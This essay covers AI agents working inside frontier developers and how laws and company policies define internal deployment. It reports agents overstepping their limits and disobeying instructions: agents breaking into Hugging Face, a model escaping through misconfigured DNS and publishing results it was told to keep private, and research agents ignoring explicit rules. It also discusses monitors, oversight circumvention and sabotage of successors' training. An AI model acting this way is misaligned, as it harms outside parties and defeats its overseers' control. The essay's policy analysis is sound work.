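# Autonomous AI agents inside frontier developers and the definition of internal deployment

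## How AI agents work inside a frontier developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current technology allows, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to their models, which is a form of external deployment, meaning that people or organisations outside the developer can use them. Internal deployment is the use of models inside the company, often newer ones than any customer has. Its boundaries are disputed, partly because the work has changed. A few years ago, internal deployment mostly meant employees asking a model questions. By 2026, much of it involved AI agents, which are models that can spend hours writing code, running experiments and checking one another's results, often with no person in conversation with them.

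Laws and company safety policies tie duties to deploying a model, and most define deployment by who receives or uses the model. These definitions are hard to apply when one agent starts another to work overnight on the company's training code.

Most of this work is AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering a developer does to build its next models. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a taxonomy from the research institute Epoch AI to divide the work into phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Between January and August, the company's researchers used agents more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

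### Instances, agents and what they can reach

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to turn input text into output text. A model instance is one running copy of the model working on one task or conversation. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once. Each has its own record of what has happened so far, so information from one instance's task doesn't reach other instances unless something passes it on.

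An agent is a model instance that runs in a loop with tools and takes many actions towards a goal without a prompt for each. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent systems, calls definitions of the term nebulous. A sub-agent is an agent started by another agent rather than by a person.

A system's affordances are the tools, data, network connections, computing power and other agents that its surroundings let it use. Its permissions are the affordances that someone has authorised it to use. For example, if an agent runs on a machine that can connect to the internet, but company rules confine the agent to internal systems, the internet connection is an affordance but not a permission.

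Autonomy is how much a system does between one human decision and the next, and the term does not imply that the system has a will of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* likewise uses the word only for technical automation without a human in the loop. An agent's autonomy also varies independently of its permissions. An agent with access to half the company's systems may need approval for every command, while one that can access only a single folder may run all night without asking for any.

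### One task, from request to merge

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new filter for training data makes a small model better at mathematics. Each step in this example is ordinary for coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

A person might start an agent's run with a paragraph of instructions to write a data filter, train one small model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, and compare their scores. A scheduled job could also start the run, as could another agent working through a longer list of ideas. The request goes to a server that holds the model's weights, where a new instance of the model begins with the instructions, some standing rules and any notes saved from earlier runs.

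The instance is connected to ordinary software that engineers call a harness or scaffold. A model by itself only produces text. When the text contains a command in an agreed format, such as one to open a file or run a test, the harness carries out the command, adds the result to the instance's record and feeds the record back to the model, which then produces its next command. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the output marks the task as finished, the run reaches a limit on time or money, or somebody stops it.

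Every command an agent runs uses an account's credentials, the keys and passwords that determine what a user can do on a computer system. If the agent uses a researcher's own credentials, it can reach nearly everything the researcher can, and the logs may show the researcher's name beside the agent's actions. The company may instead set up accounts for agents with narrower access. OpenAI's September report gives running times, spending and success rates but doesn't cover credentials, so outsiders cannot tell from it which arrangement applies.

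With those credentials the agent copies the code repository, the company's shared store of source code, into a workspace. It edits the files that load training data and runs the existing tests. It then submits two training jobs to the cluster, the pool of AI chips that the company's researchers share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November 2026, a follow-up under the same title, estimates that agents succeeded on their own at 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run and 79% of those that involved monitoring one. If those averages held for the filter experiment, the agent would probably need a person's help to launch the runs but could probably monitor them on its own.

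While the jobs wait in a queue, the agent may start sub-agents, such as one to search old experiments for comparable results and another to write the script that scores the two models. Each sub-agent is a new instance with its own loop. The first agent writes the sub-agents' instructions, which the researcher may never read.

At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every agent action before it runs, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 17 September 2026). In August, the monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews transcripts afterward and sends those it flags for further automated review, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and only about 50 cases a week reach a person.

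Other checks come at the end. If the filter is to become part of the company's code, the agent submits its change to be merged into the main copy, which every employee and every later agent builds on. Automated tests run, another agent may review the change, and a person may approve it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This gives the company a reason to hand more of the reviewing to agents.

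If the researcher wanted only the experiment, the run ends with a written summary of whether the filter helped. The researcher then decides whether to try it on a larger model. OpenAI says its people still make decisions of this kind, set research priorities, and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But the researcher bases the decision about the filter on a summary that the agent wrote. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents' apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

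*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, documents two long agent runs outside the frontier developers. A Princeton University team, with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked researchers with two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team gave agents these questions, along with thousands of dollars of model credits and computing power, and let them work for six days. According to the logs, the agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and ignored explicit rules on paper length and on how often to call for automated review. When that review did run, it caught many of the faults that the researchers later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued much as before. It took the researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, to reject both papers. These are only two cases,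 the researchers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and open-ended questions are harder than most of the work a developer's engineers hand over.

### How this differs from a chat

Someone who chats with a model reads each answer before asking for the next. This acts as an unplanned check, because a bad command in a chat window does nothing until the person copies it somewhere and runs it. An agent's output goes straight to software that executes it, so keeping a mistake from taking effect depends on the monitor, the limits on the agent's account or the review at the end.

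Runs are also long. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. In June, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 99.8% of the text that models generated for OpenAI's employees came through Codex rather than chat, compared with 16.5% for individual customers. Employees do not pay for what they use, so the difference reflects price as much as habits.

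By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at some point run four or more agents at once, and over a tenth had run sixteen or more, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A person running sixteen agents cannot follow each one step by step.

People still intervene in agents' work, though they read fewer of the individual steps. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. People step in at intervals to unblock a run or judge its result, and autonomy is measured by the length of those intervals.

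### How many agents, and whose figures

Three numbers from 2026 give the scale, and each counts something different.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes ways for outsiders to track how much of AI R&D is done by AI systems. The count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so the company-wide total is presumably higher. It doesn't measure how much work each agent does, and because sessions are idle so much of the time, the figure depends heavily on whether waiting sessions are included.

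Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November, according to a company statement quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. How fast the share has grown is less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put it at 80% in June, but The Decoder's headline about the same Anthropic paper, *When AI builds itself*, put it at over 90%. Anthropic has since revised the paper. The share of code is also a poor guide to autonomy, because it counts code Claude wrote while an engineer watched the same as code it wrote unattended.

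According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday as of November. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, added up over all agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the September figure of 3.1 into 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human workday, including sub-agents. An agent workday does not necessarily yield as much research as a human workday.

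The denominators may also differ. OpenAI's September report used workdays of human labour, but for November, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per *calendar* day, weekends included. If that reading is right and researchers work five days in seven, the November figure would be close to 8 on the September basis, and growth since September would be much steeper than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7 suggests. Researchers also use agents unevenly, which an average does not show. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 of model time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

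Both companies produced their own figures and chose what to measure. As CSET's *When AI Builds AI* pointed out in January 2026, evidence on the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The three figures are enough to show that agents inside these companies number in the tens of thousands and do a large part of the coding. They cannot be used to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, because one company reports a headcount and the other reports hours.

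### What hangs on the word "deployed"

When a company deploys a model externally, several things usually happen around the same date. Staff or outside testers check the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Engineers add safeguards against misuse, senior people approve the release, and the company publishes a report on the test results. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, now requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. It separately covers "internal use", which is a developer's use of its own model.

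Much of the testing and reporting that accompanies a public release comes late, or not at all, for agents used inside the company. As Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), when there were far fewer agents than now, the most advanced systems exist first inside the developer, and some may only ever be used there. A test just before release therefore comes after weeks or months of internal use. Published reports, as Pistillo and colleagues describe them, cover individual models at public release and leave out how a company organises its AI R&D and how much of that work agents now do.

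OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows how much the wording can matter. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of several incidents that year involving agents inside developers. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models "intended for deployment". It applied a looser rule to other research, resuming some workloads under stronger controls and keeping others on hold. On 7 August, OpenAI confined an unreleased model named Astra to research environments with higher security because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. That evidence was enough to trigger the safeguard before any deployment in the usual sense.

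The definition of internal deployment has practical consequences because of where the agents work. The filter in the example above would go into the code that prepares training data, so an error or a deliberate flaw in it could affect the next model. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, make this argument most strongly. They worry that an agent with aims its developer did not intend could influence the training of its successors or sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem. This is still a prediction, but the access it would require, to training code, evaluations and computing power, is already part of ordinary research work.

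Researchers routinely run partly trained models to check whether training is going well. If a wider definition of internal deployment made each check a deployment that needed tests and approval beforehand, research would slow badly, and reviewers might soon approve everything without proper review. The definition therefore has to exclude a researcher's brief look at an unfinished model but include 30,000 agents with access to the codebase.

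Existing law does not settle whether "deployment" includes internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly included internal use. But wording that only allows this reading is weaker than wording that requires it. They also recommended that companies explicitly cover internal deployment in their safety policies, including tests before internal use begins.

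There are four views on what should count as deployment. The availability view is that deployment happens when a developer makes a model available outside the company. The employee-use view is that internal deployment happens when staff use a model for their work. The permissions-and-autonomy view defines internal deployment by what a system may access and how much it does without approval. The continuous-assessment view is that safety duties should apply throughout development, whether or not anything counts as a deployment.

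## Deployment as making a model available outside the company

The availability view ties deployment to outside use. It comes from product regulation, where a manufacturer's duties begin when it puts a product on sale. Legislators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have all built on this view.

Defining deployment as release outside the company has advantages. A release happens in public on a particular day. The transparency report that California's SB 53 requires is due by the time of deployment and must give the model's release date (DLA Piper, 2025), so anyone can check whether the company was late. Outsiders also continue to produce evidence after the release. Although Kwon and Casper (2026) criticize rules that begin at release, they list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

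Release also changes who bears the risk. It extends use of the model from employees, whom the developer can identify, train and dismiss, to strangers, some of whom will try to misuse it. The people they harm will not have agreed to the risk. A rule that begins at release also exempts research, including the partly trained versions of a model that a developer tries and discards. Duties that began earlier could slow that work and oblige companies to share trade secrets about how they train and test models, a drawback that Kwon and Casper take seriously.

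An agent with a network connection can harm outsiders even if it has no outside users, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Much of the reasoning above assumes instead that a model does harm through the person using it. Whether the law covers agents without outside users depends on a few words in each legal text.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) declares the California Legislature's intent "to create more transparency". It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer that uses an agent to rewrite its own training code overnight is therefore not deploying it, however capable the agent is, and this use triggers no transparency report. The report would have to set out the model's intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers would also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and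 outside evaluators' role in them.

Large frontier developers have a separate set of duties covering "internal use", which Kwon and Casper go through section by section. A developer's published safety framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every quarter the developer must send regulators a confidential summary of its assessments of that risk. Its incident reports must note any link with internal use. It must also review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally".

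These clauses cover agents through the phrase "internal use". They don't mention employees, so on a natural reading they include an agent started by another agent as well as one supervised by an engineer. In both cases the developer is using its own model.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, has ten thousand agents running on it by April, and sells access to it from September. Under SB 53, the public gets the transparency report in September. Until then, people outside the company can read the company's general framework, which need not mention the model. Regulators receive the quarterly summaries. If one of the agents causes a critical safety incident in May, the company has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

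The Act does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the test could be how long the company uses the model, how much, how deeply it builds the model into other systems, or how far it relies on the results. Ten thousand agents would be extensive use on any of these measures. It is harder to say when the review is due, because the clause ties it to a decision and use can become extensive without one. Twenty researchers might try the new model for a week, a second team might then ask for it, and after a month most of the company's agents might be running on it. A cautious company would carry out the review before the first team started, but nothing in the wording clearly forbids waiting for weeks.

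### New York's RAISE Act

New York's lawmakers passed the first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, she reportedly signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would change it in the new year. The amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), after which Hochul signed it.

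The first version prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to PYMNTS, a trade news site. The scope of such a prohibition depends on what counts as deploying. The amendment replaced the whole article, including its definitions, so commentary on the 2025 text is a poor guide to the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

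In the amended text, as in California, the core meaning of "deploy" is to make a frontier model available to a third party. The duties Kwon and Casper describe in it are mainly to publish, report and register, so a company that keeps a model in-house avoids a transparency report. Under the first version, such a company might also have avoided a prohibition.

New York's clauses on internal use are nearly identical to California's and also leave "extensively" undefined. The New York Act is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. "Operates" is broad enough to cover a model with no outside users. But the Act covers only models "developed,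 deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so agents that run on servers in Texas for researchers in San Francisco may fall outside it.

### Two bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". The bill would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would prohibit those that don't comply from deploying. As Kwon and Casper point out, that sanction has no force against a system that never leaves the company. A developer could run a highly capable model internally for years in breach of the Act, and regulators would probably find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

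A newer bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, treats internal use more directly. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026). It again defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The exception is sensible because it lets a developer bring in outside testers early without triggering the duties of a release.

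Large developers would also have to publish a framework explaining how they use their risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model and, as a separate item, "whether to internally utilize such model". The clause doesn't include the word "extensively", so on its face it applies to any internal use. That would remove California's threshold problem, but the bill's definitions don't settle whether running one test on a half-trained model counts as utilising it.

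The bill is weaker on "substantial modifications", which require a new disclosure. It defines one as "a significant change in how such model is deployed". Since deploying means giving access to third parties, a developer could give its in-house agents write access to the training code, or run ten times as many of them, without literally making a substantial modification. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria, but it would have to work within that definition. Other parts of the bill are broader. Catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, that counts as a critical safety incident whether or not the model has customers.

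In a survey published in April 2025, before California and New York had settled their final texts, Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could usually be read broadly. That reading is no longer available where a statute defines "deploy" by reference to third parties. Legislators have combined this narrow definition with express duties on internal use. Those duties are firmer than ones that depend on a generous interpretation, but any obligation still attached only to "deploy" now clearly excludes internal use.

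### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is harder to interpret because it has more than one trigger and treats models differently from systems, which combine a model with other components such as software and tools. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reviews the arguments for and against covering internal deployment. He concludes that the question remains open, though he thinks the provisions fit together best if the Act covers it.

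Pistillo's most direct argument rests on the phrase "putting into service". The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, which by its definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If a developer builds a coding agent and gives it to staff in its Paris office, the definition fits fairly easily. Two other provisions could also apply. The Act covers "deployers" in the EU, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and it covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU. Pistillo argues that the latter provision could apply if the Paris staff build on a research result produced by agents in California.

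Pistillo also considers a wide reading of "placing on the market", the phrase closest to the availability view. The Act defines it in terms of supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and an EU regulation on deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo has doubts about this argument. Few people would say that a company had placed something on the market by using it in its own office, and the reading would remove most of the difference between the Act's two triggers.

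The difficulty is greater for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models and is subject to the Act's duties on systemic risk. For these models, the Act's scope clause mentions only placing on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it has never offered to anyone falls outside the Act, even if a system built on that model falls within it.

Pistillo's reply relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. An agent, with its harness and tools, is such a system, so on this reading the Act covers a model when its developer puts it to work as an agent. Kwon and Casper accept the same argument. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, apply to in-house systems built on narrow,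 weaker models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

The same recital contains the best argument on the other side, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. It states that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. An agent that screens job applicants would affect their rights, so the exemption would not cover it.

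Agents that do AI R&D are a less clear-cut case. Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and work on that scale is hard to describe as inessential to the products the company sells. The company could reply that its current products would keep running without the agents, and that much of their research will never reach a customer. The European Commission's guidelines count a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing a model on the market, which suggests that the Commission doesn't regard in-house use as exempt in itself. The guidelines and the recital are compatible if the Commission means processes that fail one of the two conditions. Recitals help to interpret the articles of an EU law and cannot override them, but this doesn't favour either side, because both rely on the same recital.

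Two exclusions for research narrow the Act's scope further. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that the company also sells or plans to sell has more than one purpose. Recital 25 separately mentions "product-oriented" research, which implies that improving a commercial model isn't scientific research in the Act's sense. Kwon and Casper conclude that agents that speed up commercial model development should not qualify.

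Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH treats research as scientific when it uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and as product-oriented when it aims to develop a product or scale up production. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour would be scientific, while work on making better use of the company's AI chips would be product-oriented. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because a project as large as the Large Hadron Collider can still be plainly scientific, and a discovery from basic AI research can become the basis of the next commercial model.

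The word "or" may also create a loophole. The exemption applies to AI systems *or* models built solely for science, so a developer might take a general-purpose model, build a dedicated research system around it, and claim the exemption for the system. Pistillo does not resolve this point.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion would cover a researcher who briefly examines an unfinished model. It would also cover much of the work of training a new model, although Pistillo finds it unclear exactly which activities qualify. It would not cover the agents doing that work, because they are already in service. Because the exclusion applies to work on a model but not to work done with one, it partly answers the worry that wider definitions would turn every experiment into a deployment.

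Geography also limits the Act's coverage. A developer that ran its agents only in the United States and shared none of their output with European staff would have a strong argument that the agents were outside the Act until it released something in Europe. For agents that European employees use, the case for coverage is fairly strong at the system level but weaker at the model level, where the duties on systemic risk apply.

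### Changing systems and hidden ones

Kwon and Casper call unclear scope one of three gaps in these laws. The other two would remain even if every law explicitly mentioned internal agents.

One gap is that most safety rules are designed for products that stay roughly the same between versions, partly because customers dislike sudden changes. Internal systems have no such customers. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February with further training, new tools and new workflows. By March it may be able to do much more than the assessment covered. But it's possible that no single change was large enough to require disclosure, because SB 53 and RAISE both let the developer set its own criteria for when a model has changed substantially. The quarterly summary would come later and would not include the underlying test data.

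The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing the problem because it treats new tools or more computing power as reasons for reassessment. But the developer still judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined".

The other gap is that a regulator often cannot demand the facts it may need to decide whether a law applies to a system until it has established that the law does apply. These facts include how much computing power went into training, what the system can do and what the company uses it for. New York's register will identify the developers, but not the models they run internally or how capable those models are. Regulators therefore depend heavily on employees who are willing to speak up. California requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report concerns, but the protection extends only to people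 responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an agent behaving strangely may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in RAISE.

Their evidence is the wording of the laws as of January 2026, and they don't document any company using these gaps to avoid a duty. The information gap also partly supports the availability view, because outsiders still can't check a company's claims for themselves until release.

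Kwon and Casper consider two kinds of replacement trigger. A functional trigger would depend on whether the company relies on a system for consequential work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the danger well but depend on what companies report about themselves. A mechanical trigger would set a limit on something like the total computing power a company has used to run a model, which would be easier to verify but only loosely related to danger. They don't choose between the two, but they argue that comparable systems should meet the same security and safety requirements inside a company as outside it.

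Despite this criticism, their own definition of internal deployment also relies on availability. They define it as making a system available for use "exclusively within the developing organization". The system is then available to the company's own staff and systems rather than to the market. The definition leaves open whether a model counts as available to someone when only another agent calls it.

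### How OpenAI translates the law into a scope

A company subject to several of these laws has to decide which of its models they cover. OpenAI published its decision for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company applies its risk assessment and mitigation process to the covered models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, for risks that come from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

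That wording closely follows SB 53 but is narrower. The statute requires a developer to address catastrophic risk from internal use, *including* the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI's sentence covers only that one internal risk, and only in some cases. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk requires both very large harm and one of a few kinds of conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee might get help with a biological weapon from an in-house model with reduced safeguards, or an agent left to work alone might follow a badly written instruction exactly and attack another company's systems. The statute would cover both cases if the harm were large enough. Neither clearly falls within OpenAI's scope, because neither has to involve a model evading its overseers.

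Other passages suggest wider coverage. If the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use (where applicable)", which implies that someone at OpenAI decides whether to allow internal use. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI commits to updating its safety report as appropriate if integrating a model into the company's own systems materially increases risk and undermines its grounds for judging that risk acceptable. Giving an agent new access to the training code could qualify. OpenAI also has a separate Preparedness Framework, which it describes as covering situations where its practices go beyond what the law requires, so the narrow wording doesn't show that it ignores other internal risks. However, outsiders cannot tell from the Frontier Governance Framework which in-house agents have been through the process, because OpenAI doesn't specify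 what the "some cases" are.

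## Internal deployment as employees using a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a model passing through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments with few outside connections. In this scheme, internal deployment begins when the company's employees use the model for practical work.

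On the employee-use view, internal deployment begins when employees start using a model, and OpenAI's safeguards change at that point. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI decided that sandboxes alone could not contain its most capable models and rebuilt its research systems, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. It now trains frontier models in environments with no live internet connection. Once a model is internally deployed, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that this raises the risk, and it relies more on the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends, and on live monitoring for agents that leak data or get around security limits.

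When employees start using a model, it also gains much more access. If these two changes always happened together, it would hardly matter which one the definition mentioned.

### An automated researcher on the research cluster

An agent that runs experiments on the research cluster fits both of OpenAI's first two stages, because OpenAI describes the research stage mainly by where the model runs and internal deployment by what people use it for. For example, the agent that tested a training-data filter did so for a researcher who planned to act on the result, which sounds like practical work. But the job was research, and the agent could have done all of it in a sandbox with no internet connection.

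What a model is used for seems a better guide to whether it is internally deployed than where it runs. The research stage makes most sense as the period when staff are studying the model itself, to find out what it can do and how it behaves. An agent that is built on a finished model and works on someone's experiment is a research tool. On that reading, most automated researchers are internally deployed, wherever they run.

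An unfinished model that does useful work is harder to classify. Suppose OpenAI trains a new model by reinforcement learning on real engineering problems, because they make good practice, and an engineer merges one of its solutions after noticing that it is better than the company's own. The model was in the research stage throughout, and no employee had assigned it any practical work. Yet the company's code now includes the output of a model that may not have passed the alignment tests OpenAI requires for internal deployment. A rule against using research-stage output in working systems would close this gap, but the company would have to throw away good code.

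OpenAI's two best-known containment failures of 2026 also fall in the research stage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of cyber capabilities. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured setting in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. No employee was using either model for practical work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* still treats the July attack as an example of an internally deployed model going rogue, so "internal deployment" already has at least two meanings in public debate.

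OpenAI does address the earlier stage. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. The company's governance framework allows risk assessment during development, and OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. But if a legislature had copied OpenAI's definition and attached safety duties only to internal deployment, those duties would not have applied in either incident.

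### How other definitions compare

In 2025, Stix and colleagues defined internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". They adapted this from the International AI Safety Report, which describes internal deployment as being for use by the system's developer. In both definitions the user is the company, so both apply whether an employee or another agent calls the model. Stix and colleagues list AI systems among those that may have privileged access. California's term "internal use" has the same advantage of covering calls by both employees and agents.

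Under this definition, access is also enough for a model to count as internally deployed. If OpenAI opens a model to its staff on a Friday, the model is internally deployed from that day, even if nobody uses it until Monday. This makes the start date clear, but it could also cover a researcher's brief look at a half-trained model. Stix and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting their paper to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities.

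The word "exclusively" creates another problem because, read literally, it means a model stops being internally deployed on the day customers can buy it, even if the company's own agents keep the same access to the training code. Stix and colleagues were writing about systems more advanced than any on the market and probably didn't intend this. A statute that borrowed their wording would need to omit "exclusively".

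The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, asked companies in its 2025 survey about "broad internal deployment" without defining "broad". Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI answered. One company reported that outside evaluators had finished testing for situational awareness, scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend) and cyber-offence before broad internal deployment. Another reported that outside tests finished afterwards. One company said its formal safety testing requirements for internal deployment were looser than those for external release, and another said it had none.

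OpenAI did not choose an option on required testing. It pointed to its commitment to add safeguards during development for models that reach the "Critical" capability level or are forecast to reach it, whether or not it releases them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a similar commitment for models that reach the level. OpenAI had no such model at the time, so it was describing what it would do later, and it did not say what it required of the models its staff were already using.

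These answers are hard to compare because a company that had opened a model to a tenth of its staff could honestly have told the Institute either that broad internal deployment had begun or that it hadn't. The list of possible safeguards was more specific. One company ticked five, including logging, analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, and time-limited access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. Another ticked only logging. Logging and analysis work equally well when an agent writes the prompt, but time-limited access for staff requires a staff member to approve.

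Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework base their safeguards on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the frontier model evaluator METR, quotes both as they stood that December. Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy, used capability thresholds to decide when "deployment and security measures should be strengthened". Google DeepMind set critical capability levels for misuse, for machine-learning research and development, and for misalignment. The research and development levels are the most relevant to the agents discussed here, because they concern a model's ability to speed up AI development.

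A capability threshold determines how strong the safeguards must be, but it doesn't settle whether a model used inside the company counts as deployed. The answer can determine whether the deployment safeguards apply at all. METR found these safeguards in all twelve policies it compared, and describes them as measures against "unauthorized use of a model's dangerous capabilities". An agent that damages a system while following its own company's instructions isn't an unauthorised user. Only eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development, so in the other four, how far the policy constrained internal use could depend heavily on how the company interpreted "deployment".

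### The case for tracing every agent to a person

Defenders of the employee-use view can reply that each of these agents runs because somebody wrote its instructions, set its schedule or built the agent that started it. If a company keeps proper records, it can trace any run back to a person or team who can be held accountable for it.

People can use something without being present. A payroll department uses its software when a scheduled run starts at three in the morning, even though everyone in the department is asleep. On this broad understanding of "use", a researcher whose agent works overnight on an experiment is an employee using a model, and the agent's sub-agents are also in use by that employee. This also fits how OpenAI's staff work, since nearly all of them use Codex agents, according to unverified company figures that The Next Web reported in June.

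The view is also easy to administer. A company can list which employees may use an unreleased model, and an auditor can quickly check that list against the login records. Stix and colleagues recommend tiered access based on what each employee needs and possibly on their security clearance. No record this simple exists for tens of thousands of agents whose tools and tasks change daily.

People are also a large part of the risk. Transformer describes how a malicious insider could use an unrestricted model to plan a major cyberattack or hand the model's weights to a foreign government. An access list directly limits how many people could try. A definition that covers only what agents do unsupervised might overlook a malicious employee who supervises an agent closely.

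Withdrawing a model is also simpler under this definition. In 2026 OpenAI took an unreleased model away from its staff after several incidents, including one in which the model hacked its way onto the internet and published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. The company later returned the model to internal use with improved safeguards. One employee said that OpenAI had taken down a "well loved system" and somewhat slowed its own research by doing so. Staff knew when the model was withdrawn and when it returned, which would be unclear if internal deployment were defined without reference to who may use a model.

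### What Anthropic's 80% figure measures

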